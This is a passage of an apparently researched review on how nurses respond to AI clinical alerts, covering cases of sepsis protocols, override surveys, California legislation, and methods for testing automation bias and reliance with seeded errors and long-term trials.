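There is a good case for requiring some response to an alert. Without a rule, an inexperienced nurse may hesitate to wake a doctor, and a busy one may put off a visit to the patient. A required call also protects the nurse from complaints about calling unnecessarily. Whether a rule is sensible depends on the action it requires. A false alert wastes ten minutes if the nurse has to check the patient, but it could injure the patient if she has to start an unneeded treatment. With a positive predictive value of 14%, a rule that requires treatment therefore needs to be much easier to override than one that requires a visit.

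### When a sepsis alert becomes an order

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a dispute over a sepsis alert at a hospital in Henderson, Nevada. Adam Hart, a nurse with 14 years at the hospital, was helping in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure and the electronic system flagged sepsis. The charge nurse, who runs the shift, told him to take the patient's vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the patient's collarbone, a sign that her kidneys were failing, and warned that a large volume of fluid could flood her lungs. The charge nurse insisted, citing the alert, and Hart refused. A doctor who overheard them instead ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

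Hart did not believe that fluids were right for this patient, so if he had given in, it would not have been automation bias. It is unclear from the article whether the charge nurse believed the alert or felt bound by the protocol. The alert may have been correct, since the patient had very low blood pressure and may well have had sepsis. The danger came from a standard treatment that didn't suit her. A more accurate model would not have prevented the conflict, although a protocol with an exception for kidney failure might have. This is Hart's account. The hospital would not comment on the case but said that AI supports its staff's judgement and does not supersede it.

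Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* retells a Wall Street Journal report about Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, who received a sepsis alert for a patient with leukaemia. She was sure that the alert was wrong and that the algorithm had not allowed for the leukaemia. Hospital rules required nurses to follow the sepsis protocol after an alert unless a doctor approved an override. This rule provides a check, since a doctor may know something the nurse doesn't. But a nurse who disagrees with an alert has to find a doctor, and on a night shift that may take longer than carrying out the protocol.

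Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in Modesto, California, told Scientific American about a milder rule that requires staff to evaluate every alert from a central monitoring team. He estimates that about half the alerts are false. Evaluating them takes nurses away from patients they already know to be at high risk. *Risky Business* (Hwang, 2024) reports his estimate that following up false alerts could take him close to an hour, in part because he has to call the attending physician and both of them have to write a report. He added that the system misses many of the sickest patients and gives "a false sense of security", and that he finds these patients by asking their nurses whether they are worried. Kaiser Permanente told Scientific American that it rigorously tests its tools and monitors them continuously, and that its care teams make the decisions.

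If Mitchell's estimate is right, half of these alerts are true, compared with 14% in the invented example, yet he still considers them a burden. A hospital therefore can't use positive predictive value alone to predict how much a rule will burden its nurses. The burden also depends on the paperwork and telephone calls that follow each alert.

Sometimes nobody tells nurses how to respond to an alert. In 2023, UC Davis began a trial of the BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks vital signs, on its bone marrow transplant unit. Beebe told Scientific American that the alerts reported changes without specifics, and that managers could not say clearly how quickly nurses should respond. She often followed up on alarms and found nothing. The hospital dropped the device after about a year, saying its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring. According to Beebe, nurses recognised the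 sickest patients much faster than the sensor did.

These reports show that alerts can become orders, but not how often this happens. They also draw on some of the same people. Beebe, a union representative, appears in Hwang's article, Scientific American, Becker's Hospital Review and IBJ's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, and Mitchell appears in the first two. Wells and Park write that hospitals often give nurses no guidance about who is responsible when a tool makes an error, citing a National Nurses United press release and the Scientific American article. The claim may be correct, but these sources are not independent evidence for it.

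### What nurses say about overriding

Surveys reach more people but mostly record opinions and intentions. In the Black Book survey, 38% of the 202 nurses felt safe overriding AI. The margin of error would be about seven percentage points for a random sample of that size, and market-research panels are seldom random. The survey also asked about consequences, and TechTarget reports that 49% used workarounds to reduce alerts and 33% were less willing to report a near miss. The second figure is worrying because near-miss reports are one of the few ways a hospital can learn that a tool is wrong. In addition, 51% said that employers used data from AI in performance reviews or coaching, which could explain why nurses who are officially allowed to override may not feel safe doing so.

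National Nurses United surveyed 2,300 of its members in early 2024. Hwang reports that 29% could not override the system when they disagreed with it. Among nurses whose hospitals used automated predictions of outcomes, complications and discharge needs, 40% could not change the scores to reflect their own judgement, according to Advisory Board (2024). These figures measure something different from the 38% in the Black Book survey, because a nurse who cannot edit a score may still be free to ignore it, and one who can edit it may fear her manager's reaction. The respondents belonged to a union that was campaigning on the subject, so the percentages may be higher than among nurses in general.

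The Romanian questionnaire study, from a single hospital, also measured nurses' intention to override on a scale from 8 to 40. The average was 9.4 among nurses with low alert fatigue and 18.9 among those with high alert fatigue, still below the midpoint of 24. Of the factors analyzed, alert fatigue had the strongest association with override intention, and together the factors explained 34% of the variation. Nurses on rotating or night shifts scored about 24% higher than those on day shifts, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for fatigue, distress and other factors.

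Part of the link between alert fatigue and override intention is probably due to overlapping questions, because the fatigue scale included dismissing alerts reflexively, which is close to what the override scale was meant to predict. A high override score is also not necessarily bad. In one scenario, the AI classes a stable patient as high-risk, and the nurse rates how likely she would be to dismiss the alert and continue with her own plan. If the patient really is stable, dismissing the alert would be appropriate reliance. The study had no logs of what nurses did, and only 47 of the 239 nurses had received formal training or orientation on any of the tools, so many answers may reflect general attitudes to AI.

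The study does provide a clue about forced compliance. Its measure of moral distress, the strain of knowing the right action but feeling unable to take it, included feeling pressure to follow a recommendation against one's own judgement. Moral distress accounted for about a third of the association between alert fatigue and override intention, and this part was weaker in teams where nurses felt safe to speak up. Nurses who can object openly may have less need to dismiss alerts on principle. But all the answers came from a single survey, so the study cannot show whether alert fatigue, moral distress or override intention came first.

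*Nurses' Experiences Using AI in Clinical Practice* (Scott, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of nurses who had used AI tools, and 17 of the studies reported that the tools were useful in some way. Benefits included earlier detection of deterioration and more confidence in decisions. In a study of 13 emergency nurses in the US, some called an AI triage tool a "safety net". Such a tool is helpful if nurses decide first and it catches what they missed, but it gives false reassurance if they check less carefully because they expect it to catch their mistakes.

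The review is less current than its date suggests, because its last search was in September 2023 and one of its studies dates from 1994. It covers reported experience rather than patient outcomes, and in some of the studies nurses were a small minority of the participants. Scott and colleagues sorted the findings with a model of technology acceptance and acknowledge that this may have hidden moral distress and professional responsibility. Only two studies contributed to the category that included pressure from managers, colleagues or policy. The review gives good reason to think that many nurses value these tools, but almost no evidence about how often hospitals compel nurses to follow them.

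### Who has the last word?

Nurses' organisations and hospitals largely agree that a clinician should make the final decision, but they disagree about what that requires of a hospital. In a bill of rights printed in its *National Nurse magazine April-May-June 2024* (2024), National Nurses United demands that nurses be able to override AI when clinically appropriate "without the threat of discipline or discharge". The union also wants regulators to test and approve the technology before hospitals use it. It does not rule out that AI could help its members, as Mills Rodrigo notes, but it would rather hospitals hired more nurses. More staff would help nurses who have no time to check an alert. Where a rule compels nurses to follow AI, the union has used bargaining. Hwang reports that when nurses at Keck Medicine of USC in Los Angeles were preparing a picket over software that rates how much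 care each patient needs, management issued a memo giving registered nurses the final decision on nursing hours.

The AI Now Institute goes further and argues that meeting technical benchmarks is not enough. Wells and Park also ask how a tool changes nurses' work and who gains power over them. Hart's case partly supports them, because the conflict was about authority and would have arisen even if the alert had been correct. But accuracy still matters a great deal to a nurse who has to answer every alert, since halving the false ones would save her much of the time she spends responding.

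The American Nurses Association held a meeting on AI in nursing in April 2026. According to HIT Consultant's summary, the resulting report calls for nurses to have final authority over all care decisions and for tools whose output they can understand. Such authority would exceed nurses' legal powers, since they usually can't prescribe fluids or cancel a doctor's order. It would be more practical to let nurses pause an automated protocol until someone with the power to change it has seen the patient.

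Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, which includes the association, sees more to gain. In an interview, *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI* (Hagland, 2026), he warned that tools built without nurses may add to their burden, but he called sepsis detection exciting. He gave the example of a heart rate that rises over six hours from 87 to 92, 107 and then 125. Someone looking at one reading at a time may react only to the last, whereas a model can pick up the trend and combine it with the nurse's notes and the patient's history. His argument is about what such models could do and doesn't address what a hospital should require after an alert.

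A wound-care nurse at Mount Sinai in New York came up with the idea for a tool that predicts bedsores. Robbie Freeman, a former bedside nurse who now leads the hospital's digital work, told Scientific American that many staff use it, partly because the wound-care nurse trains her colleagues herself. Bedsore prevention may also be an easier case, since nurses control most of the response and a false alert usually means turning the patient a little more often.

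California has written part of this agreement into law with Assembly Bill 1979, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve licensed staff's ability to exercise independent judgement when AI informs care, according to Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026). The Chinese-language newspaper World Journal reported in *加州新法 禁AI獨立執行醫療任務 須確保由專業人員判斷決策* that the state's hospital association was neutral on the law and said clinicians should keep the final decision.

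Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a companion bill, AB 2575. According to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), the bill would have barred employers from retaliating against workers for following or not following a decision-support system. It would also have stopped developers and hospitals from escaping liability by arguing that a clinician should have overridden a wrong output. Without those protections, a nurse may be disciplined for overriding an alert or blamed for following it. Newsom objected that the bill's standard of proof was impractical and that the state's labour commissioner lacks the medical expertise to judge such disputes. The second objection has some force, because somebody would have to decide whether an override was clinically reasonable. A similar federal bill, the *Right to Override Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), went to a Senate committee in October 2025.

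It is unclear whether AB 1979 would change a rule like the one Beebe described. A hospital could argue that the doctor who approves or refuses the override is a licensed professional exercising independent judgement. A nurse could reply that the law protects her judgement too, within her own scope of practice, and that she cannot exercise it if she must carry out the protocol until a doctor is free.

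## How can a test tell support of judgement from its displacement?

A tool supports clinical judgement if nurses do better with it when its output is right, and no worse than they would alone when its output is wrong. If they improve only because they follow the output, they will also follow it when it is wrong, and it has displaced their judgement. To tell the difference, testers need cases in which the output is wrong, an independent standard for identifying them, and nurses who judge the same cases without the tool.

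An invented example shows why an overall average isn't enough. Nurses read 100 patients' records and decide whether to call for help for each patient. An AI tool gives the right answer for 90 of the patients.

| Right answers | Where the AI is right (90 cases) | Where the AI is wrong (10 cases) | All 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Nurses alone | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Nurses with the tool | 86 | 3 | 89 |

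With the tool, the nurses' right answers rise from 80 to 89 in total but fall from eight to three on the ten cases where the AI is wrong. A hospital that saw only the total would have good reason to buy the tool, because wrong output is too rare for this drop to outweigh the gains elsewhere. If nurses kept the same success rates with right and with wrong output, the tool would raise the average as long as the AI was wrong in fewer than about 24% of cases.

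The nurses gained 14 cases and lost five. Patients are worse off if the average lost case does more than 2.8 times as much harm as the average gained case prevents. A hospital might accept that exchange for wound dressings but not for a deterioration score. A tool can do more good than harm and still displace judgement, so a test should report both gains and losses.

### Counting acceptance and switching

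Because the decision in the example is yes or no, the table already gives two measures. The nurses agreed with wrong advice in 7 of 10 cases and rejected correct advice in 4 of 90. Nurses working alone would have given the same wrong answer as the AI in 2 of those 10 cases, so the tool raised their error rate in these cases by 50 percentage points, from 20% to 70%.

The table can't show how many nurses switched from a correct first answer to a wrong one. To count them, testers must record each nurse's answer before she sees the AI's output. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for this kind of data, and most of them use only the cases where the first answer differs from the advice. As an example, suppose the same nurses answered every case before and after seeing the output, and changed an answer only to adopt the AI's. They would have corrected 14 of the 18 answers they first got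 wrong where the AI was right, and abandoned five of the eight they first got right where the AI was wrong.

| Measure | Calculation | Example | Needs first answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with wrong advice | Wrong outputs followed ÷ all wrong outputs | 7/10 = 70% | No |
| Rejection of correct advice | Correct outputs not followed ÷ all correct outputs | 4/90 = 4% | No |
| Agreement fraction | Answers that match the AI's ÷ all answers | 93/100 = 93% | No |
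| Switch fraction | Changes to the AI's answer ÷ first answers that differed from it | 19/26 = 73% | Yes |
| Switching from correct to wrong | Correct first answers given up for wrong advice ÷ correct first answers that met wrong advice | 5/8 = 63% | Yes |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Correct first answers kept ÷ correct first answers that met wrong advice | 3/8 = 38% | Yes |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Wrong first answers corrected ÷ wrong first answers that met correct advice | 14/18 = 78% | Yes |
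| Accuracy after disagreement | Right final answers ÷ first answers that differed from the AI's | 17/26 = 65% | Yes |

Without the assumption about why nurses changed their answers, the totals show only that nurses gave up between five and seven of their eight correct answers. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 93% agreement fraction as a high acceptance rate, even though it includes the seven wrong outputs that nurses followed.

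For answers on a scale, such as a rating of concern, researchers use the weight of advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as the degree to which people move their answer towards the AI's. If a nurse puts a patient's risk at 50%, sees the AI's prediction of 10% and revises her estimate to 30%, she has moved halfway, so the weight is 0.5. Like the switch fraction, this measures how much she relied on the advice but not whether she should have.

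Researchers have no standard set of measures, and hardly any of their data comes from professionals. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments with objective measures of appropriate reliance. Ten used RAIR, nine used RSR, and 20 recruited laypeople or other novices. A hospital that finds an RSR of 38% in a group of nurses therefore has no norm for nurses to compare it with and needs its own comparison group. Raees and Papangelis also warn against using trust questionnaires instead of objective measures, since people can express high trust in a system that merely agrees with them.

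### Poor discrimination or too much trust?

A nurse may accept wrong advice because she accepts nearly everything, or because she can't tell wrong advice from right. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, separates the two. Sensitivity, written d′, is the ability to tell two kinds of case apart. Response bias is the leaning towards one answer whatever the case. For advice, the formulas are:

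d′ = z(share of correct advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

bias = −½ × [z(share of correct advice accepted) + z(share of wrong advice accepted)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. In the 26 cases of disagreement, the invented nurses accepted 78% of the correct advice and 63% of the wrong advice. Their d′ is low, at about 0.45, and their bias is −0.54, where a negative number means they lean towards accepting advice.

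Participants in real studies showed about the same sensitivity as the invented nurses, but the opposite bias. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, combined ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, including dermatologists, doctors looking for lesions in colonoscopies, and laypeople, but no group of nurses. When the AI disagreed with them, people adopted its advice in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% where it was wrong. These averages give a d′ of roughly 0.43 and a bias of +0.63. Telling the invented nurses to be more sceptical might make them behave like these participants, who kept more of their own right answers but also rejected two-thirds of the advice that would have corrected them.

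The same theory applies to the patients themselves, with "needs help" as the signal. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that a person with an automated aid does best with two thresholds for action, a lower one after an alert and a higher one when there is none. A nurse who is slower to call about a patient with a low score may therefore be using the score properly. She shows automation bias if she gives it too much weight.

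To calculate nurses' sensitivity to patients' needs (d′), testers have to know how many of the 100 patients needed help. Suppose 20 did. Without the tool, nurses might call for help for 16 of those 20 and for 16 of the other 80, which makes 80 right answers and a d′ of 1.68. With the tool, they might call for 15 and 6, which makes 89 right answers and a d′ of 2.11. They are then better at distinguishing patients who need help from those who don't, but they miss one more patient who needed it. Testers should therefore report missed calls and unnecessary calls separately.

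Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separately measure how much performance people lose by following an AI too often or too rarely and how much they lose by following it in the wrong cases. They define reliance as the share of disagreements in which the person follows the AI, which is 19 of 26 here. Nurses who always knew which side was right would have followed it 18 times and scored 98 out of 100, missing only the two cases where they and the AI were both wrong. Nurses who followed it 19 times but chose those cases as well as possible would have scored 97. The invented nurses scored 89, so they lost one case by following the AI slightly too often and eight by following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues instead compare people with a rational decision-maker who has only the available information, and who would usually score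 lower than one with perfect knowledge.

They also criticise the usual definition of appropriate reliance, under which a nurse over-relies whenever she accepts wrong output, even if it was likely to be right and nothing in the record contradicted it. The objection is fair, and it affects the choice of test cases, because a wrong output measures a nurse's judgement only if she has some way of finding out that it is wrong.

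### Answer first, separate groups or crossover

In an answer-first test, the nurse judges the case, sees the output and may then revise her answer. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this arrangement or a longer version of it. It is the only common design that shows when a nurse changes a particular answer after seeing the output. But on the ward, a nurse often sees the score before the patient. Berger and colleagues found that people tend to defend an answer they have already given, so the design probably understates over-reliance and overstates under-reliance. The nurse also gets a second look at the case, and might have corrected some mistakes without any AI. Testers can check this by asking a few nurses to answer twice with no output in between.

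In a separate-groups design, one group of nurses has the tool throughout and the other never has it. This is the most realistic comparison because the output can appear when and where it would on the ward. However, nurses differ in skill, so testers need more of them. If 70% of the group with the tool and 20% of the group without it give the wrong answer, the tool raised the error rate by about 50 percentage points, but testers cannot tell which nurses answered wrongly because of it.

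In a crossover, every nurse works both with and without the tool, and half the nurses start with it. Comparing each nurse with herself removes differences in skill between nurses. However, the first half can affect the second. A nurse who has just noticed a mistake by the AI may examine the next patient more carefully, even when the tool is off, and one who has learned from the tool which signs matter may do better without it afterwards. A nurse would also remember a patient she had already judged, so testers need two sets of cases and must swap which set nurses judge with the tool. In the German wound experiment, everyone saw the images without AI first, so practice or tiredness could explain part of any difference between the two halves.

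Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 trials of algorithmic advice, mostly outside nursing. Of the 189 trials that randomised people, 124 used separate groups and 65 used a crossover design. Another 52 randomised each decision, usually so that everyone worked through both assisted and unassisted cases. This design is efficient, but no ward shows the score for some patients and hides it for others.

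For a deterioration score, it seems best to get the main result by comparing separate groups of nurses, and to use a smaller answer-first test to study how nurses switch their answers. A test of a wound-image classifier could reasonably be answer-first throughout if the software makes nurses enter their own label before it reveals the AI's.

### Choosing the wrong outputs

Lyell, Lustig and colleagues, in *Using Clinical Simulation to Evaluate AI-Enabled Decision Support*, show how to seed errors in AI findings, though they tested 34 medical students, not nurses. They wrote nine short patient cases, each with a chest X-ray. For every case they also wrote two sets of AI findings, one that fitted the true diagnosis and one that was plausible but false. A radiologist checked the cases and the answers. The computer randomly gave each student three cases with correct findings, three with wrong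 findings and three with none. Since the same X-ray came with correct findings for some students and wrong ones for others, the difficulty of an X-ray could not be mistaken for the effect of wrong findings.

The students diagnosed 60% of cases correctly without AI findings, 81% with correct findings and 49% with wrong ones. The researchers had told them that the AI was occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check it. The support failed the criterion at the start of this section. On these figures, though, it would raise average accuracy if fewer than about two-thirds of its findings were wrong.

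Invented errors may not resemble the ones a real tool makes. If the tool already exists, testers can run it on past patients, or on current ones without showing staff the output, and collect the cases it gets badly wrong. They should then give those cases to nurses without the output. If most of these nurses judge the patient correctly, clinical judgement can catch the error. If hardly any do, the case belongs in a study of the algorithm. The test cases should include both falsely high and falsely low scores, because a nurse who catches a falsely high score by looking at a comfortable patient may still be reassured by a falsely low one. They should also include the most dangerous errors, however rare.

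The number of errors is harder to choose. If a tool is wrong for one patient in 50 and each nurse judges 20 patients, about two-thirds of the nurses will see no wrong output. Testers therefore have to include errors more often than they occur on the ward, which may make nurses more wary. The timing of errors matters too. Wang and Baiocchi cite experiments in which early mistakes made people sceptical of later advice. However, in the speed-dating data that Tajima used, laypeople relied on the AI only slightly more when it was more accurate, so the share of errors may matter less than expected.

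One way round the problem is to begin with a run of correct outputs, as in the radiology experiment, where the first ten suggestions were correct, and to analyse the first wrong output each nurse sees separately. Nurses then meet that error with the trust they would have on an ordinary shift, and their responses to later errors show whether they become more careful. Another way is to show one group errors in 10% of cases and another group errors in 30%, and see whether the second group catches a larger share of the errors.

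Testers also have to decide beforehand how large a drop in nurses' accuracy they will tolerate when the tool's output is wrong, because no test can prove that there is no drop. If nurses alone get 80% of these cases right and the hospital will accept a drop of up to ten percentage points, the test needs about 200 decisions made with wrong output and another 200 on the same cases without the tool. This gives an 80% chance of ruling out a larger drop if there is really none, and keeps the risk of a false pass at the usual 5%. Fifty nurses in each group, with four such cases each, would supply the decisions. The calculation treats decisions as independent, so the test needs more nurses if a few of them make most of the errors.

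### Joint Activity Testing

Joint Activity Testing, the method behind the Ohio State experiment, looks separately at challenging cases where the AI is strong, mediocre and poor, so that an average doesn't hide the differences. In AI Frontiers, Morey, Rayo and Woods also require testers to study the people and the AI together, because results for the algorithm alone don't show how its output changes people's decisions.

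For a deterioration score, testers would run the tool on past patients whose outcomes they know. A bleeding patient with a high score is a case of strong AI performance, while an ill patient with a low score is a case of poor performance. A mediocre case might be a patient with a predicted risk of 45% who later goes to intensive care. Testers would want both emergencies and non-emergencies at each level of AI performance, since otherwise a nurse could do well by worrying about every patient. They would then compare nurses with and without the tool at each level.

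The mediocre cases show how far the AI's performance can slip before nurses would do better without it, but they are easy to leave out because they produce neither impressive successes nor alarming failures. If nurses still benefit at 45%, the tool has some room for error. If they already do worse than they would alone, the tool is safe only while it is very accurate, and a change in the ward's mix of patients could make it harmful.

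Morey, Rayo and Woods also warn against simply patching each failure that a test uncovers, because every test misses some weaknesses and a patch can introduce new ones. They would rather find out whether professionals can recognise and recover from failures that nobody foresaw. This goes further than the FDA's usual remedy of repeating the test on the changed part of a product. It also calls for a different kind of test case, because a nurse who rates a record only once has no chance to recover from a failure. In a simulated shift, a patient could slowly get worse while the tool's score stayed low, and testers could time how long the nurse took to stop trusting the score.

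The method's designers acknowledge that it takes planning and expertise, and that it is slower and more expensive than an automated test of the algorithm. They are developing software and a step-by-step guide so that people without much statistical training can run a simpler version. They report that every one of their tests has revealed significant vulnerabilities in technology that looked impressive in isolation, and that organisations used the results to decide whether to accept the technology, reject it or keep investing in it. They also say that testing people with the AI is currently the only reliable way to predict its effects in real use. Their argument is sound, but they do not compare their test results with what happened after an organisation started using the tool.

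### An accuracy threshold of 0.89

A test with nurses would be less pressing if a hospital could read the answer off the algorithm's accuracy. Tajima's 2026 simulation comes closest to offering this. Its fuller version predicts how often a clinician with an AI tool will be wrong:

error rate = R(1 − A) + (1 − R)(1 − p)

R is the probability that the nurse follows the AI, A is the AI's accuracy, and p is her own accuracy when she decides for herself. The first term covers errors from following wrong output, and the second covers errors from deciding for herself. If she follows the AI 80% of the time, the AI is right 90% of the time, and she is right in 80% of the cases she decides for herself, the error rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.12, or 12%.

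The best-known result comes from a simpler version that leaves out the second term and so assumes that the clinician never makes a mistake on her own. For novices with complex tasks, Tajima's equation puts R at about 0.94 when the AI is highly accurate. To keep errors below 10%, A must then be at least about 0.89, since 0.94 × 0.106 is just under 0.10. With the second term restored and a clinician who is right only 60% of the time, the threshold rises only to about 0.92, because these novices hardly ever decide for themselves. If people follow nearly all of the AI's advice, their error rate is nearly the AI's error rate, so the threshold mostly restates the 10% error limit as a requirement that the AI be right about 90% of the time.

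The simpler version gives a threshold of about 0.81 for experienced clinicians with simple tasks, who follow the AI much less. Under the full formula, if these clinicians' own accuracy is 70% or less, no tool can bring errors below 10%, because they will override even a perfect one too often.

The evidence behind the numbers is weak. Tajima estimated the link between accuracy and reliance from nine data points, all from speed-dating experiments with laypeople, and read seven of them off published graphs by eye. The effects of experience and task complexity are the author's assumptions. Tajima calls the thresholds illustrative, recommends using them only to compare kinds of user and task, and says that a tool that meets a threshold still needs tests of nurses' behaviour before it is used.

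More fundamentally, the formula is limited by its assumption that R is the same whether the AI is right or wrong in a given case. This assumption rules out appropriate reliance. It also means that nurse and tool together can never do better than the better of the two alone, because the formula is a weighted average of their error rates. In the invented example, R = 0.9 gives an error rate of 11%, the same as the nurses' error rate. But the formula implies 88 right answers where the AI is right and about one where it is wrong, whereas the nurses had 86 and three.

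Tajima tried a variant of the model in which clinicians catch more of the AI's mistakes. If novices with complex tasks accepted wrong advice half as often as the basic model assumes, the AI accuracy needed to keep errors below 20% would fall from 0.78 to 0.52. The required accuracy therefore depends heavily on how often nurses accept wrong output, which the model assumes but a test with seeded errors measures.

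### What nurses looked at, checked and said

Two nurses may both correctly decide that the patient in bed 1 needs nothing, even though one took his pulse, watched him breathe and looked at his wound while the other only saw a low score. Their decisions don't show this difference. In the invented example, the nurses' first answers match the advice in 74 of the 100 cases, so in most cases only how they reach their decisions can show whether they are still exercising judgement.

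In a simulation, testers can record which vital signs and notes the nurse opened before she decided, whether she repeated a measurement, whether she examined the patient, and what she told the surgeon. Telling the surgeon "his score is low but he's grey and his belly is hard" is evidence that she made her own assessment, whereas "his score is seven" is not. If nurses look at the trend in breathing rate for 90% of patients without the tool but only 50% with it, the missed checks may have done no harm so far, provided the output was right for those patients, but the nurses are less likely to catch the next error. Testers can collect this evidence from every case, including those without a seeded error.

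A good score should let nurses spend less time on patients who are well, so a test that penalised every skipped check would favour tools that save no work. The checks that matter are those that could expose the tool's known weaknesses. For example, if a score tends to miss infection after bowel surgery, testers should see whether nurses still examine patients who have had that surgery.

Raters can use rubrics to score the whole process. Kathie Lasater developed a widely used one from Tanner's model for nursing students in simulation. It divides the model's four steps into 11 dimensions, such as seeking information and making sense of data, and describes four levels of performance for each. A rater could use it to identify a nurse who responds well but notices less when the tool is on, which a right-or-wrong score would not show. Teachers use the rubric to follow students' development, so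 testers would first have to show that it can distinguish between experienced nurses. Raters should also not know whether the output was right, because they may find a nurse's reasoning more convincing when they know it led to the right answer.

Researchers are only beginning to study nurses' reasoning with AI in this way. In a conference abstract published by the European Wound Management Association (EWMA, 2026), José Alves and two colleagues at the Catholic University of Portugal describe a doctoral project on preventing pressure injuries in intensive care, which has no results yet. They plan to analyse the questions nurses ask a clinical chatbot, to learn what nurses need help with. In a pilot simulation, nurses will then assess written cases with and without AI support while the researchers rate their judgement, ask how confident they are and estimate their mental workload from recordings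 of brain activity. The chatbot questions may prove more useful than the brain recordings, because a fall in workload is as ambiguous here as it is on the NASA-TLX.

### After months of use

A nurse who first uses a tool on the day of the test may use it differently after six months. Wang and Baiocchi found that only 51 of the 274 trials they reviewed (19%) examined how the effect changed with repeated use or whether it persisted after the tool was removed. The count is approximate because this was a rapid review in which an AI program did the screening and one person checked the data. They define four effects, which the following table illustrates with invented figures for the percentage of decisions nurses get right six months into a trial. In this example, nurses who have never had the tool get 80% right.

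| Effect | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Nurses who get the tool today (86%) against nurses who have never had it | +6 points |
| Habituation | Nurses who have used it for six months (83%) against nurses who get it today | −3 points |
| Global | Nurses who have used it for six months against nurses who have never had it | +3 points |
| Skilling | Nurses who lose it today after six months (76%) against nurses who have never had it | −4 points |

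The immediate and habituation effects add up to the global one. In this example the tool helps, but the benefit is wearing off and nurses have become worse at working without it. An ordinary trial would show only the three-point gain. If the tool instead did harm at first and the harm faded, the hospital would have reason to let nurses practise in simulation before they used it on patients. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviewing users when a benefit fades, because the figures can't show whether users have begun to follow all of the tool's advice or ignore all of it.

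They propose a stepped double wedge design to estimate all four effects. Some people have the tool throughout, some never have it, some start using it at staggered times, and some start with it and lose it at staggered times. Randomising each decision doesn't work here, because people who see the output for only half of their patients build up only half of the habit.

In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, people increasingly agree with the AI, whether it is right or wrong. Suppose the AI is right in 90% of cases, and long use raises nurses' rate of agreement with it by 20 percentage points, both when it is right and when it is wrong. Their average accuracy rises by 16 points, though a trial that gave them the output for half of their patients would show a gain of only eight. In the cases where the AI is wrong, their accuracy falls by 20 points. Because growing automation bias can look like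 improving skill, a hospital that uses this design should calculate the four effects separately for wrong outputs.

Few hospitals could run the full design. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulation of growing automation bias, the design needed at least about 175 people to estimate the overall effect better than randomising each decision if the bias was strong, and about 3,700 if it was weak. The design also assumes that users don't influence one another, but nurses on a ward talk about their tools, so a hospital would have to randomise whole wards. A hospital could run a smaller version by introducing a tool on some wards six months before others, then giving nurses from both groups the same simulated cases on the day the later wards start.

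The skilling effect is a test for lost skill, and it requires taking the tool away. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose regular "AI-off" assessments and a simple rate of drift:

drift = (unaided performance now − unaided performance earlier) ÷ time between the two assessments

If nurses get 80% of cases right without the tool in January and 74% in July, their unaided accuracy has drifted by −1 percentage point a month. Di Santi and Florida argue that a tool shouldn't improve joint performance while making this drift worse, but they have tested the idea only on simulated agents. The calculation also has no comparison group, so harder cases or more new graduates in July would look like lost skill, and a general improvement in training could hide a real loss. Nurses who have never had the tool would provide the comparison,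 but they become harder to find as tools spread, and new nurses may never have worked without one.

A hospital should run such assessments in simulation, because switching off a deterioration score on a live ward could put patients at risk. It should also assess nurses twice, some days apart. A nurse who has used the score to plan her rounds may do badly on the first day without it because her routine has gone, and recover within a week. If she is still missing deteriorating patients after that, she has probably lost some of her ability to notice the signs. A written case that lists signs such as grey skin and a rising pulse doesn't test whether she would notice them, so the assessment needs a simulated patient whose signs she must look for herself.

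## Which designs and training reduce over-reliance?

A remedy for over-reliance has to make nurses reject more wrong output without making them reject much more correct output. Making them warier of all output doesn't achieve this. In the hypothetical test of 100 cases, the tool led nurses to correct 14 wrong answers and abandon five right ones, a net gain of nine. If a remedy simply made nurses half as likely to change their answers, they would keep two or three more right answers but make seven fewer corrections, and the net gain would fall to four or five.

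Remedies for over-reliance also take effort, and people may respond by ignoring the tool. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites a field study of radiologists in three departments. In two of them, the radiologists found weighing the AI's input so burdensome that they stopped using the AI.

### Explanations

An explanation shows the user the grounds for an output, such as the vital signs that raised a score or the part of a photograph that led to a label. Designers hope that a nurse who sees poor grounds will reject the output. In the Ohio State experiment, whose participants were mostly nursing students, adding annotations to a prediction made no significant difference. Among other clinicians, almost every type of explanation changes how much weight they give to AI advice but does not necessarily help them tell correct advice from wrong, according to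 *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026).

The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map of the areas that most influenced it. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. A heat map shows surgeons where to look, but they still have to judge what is there.

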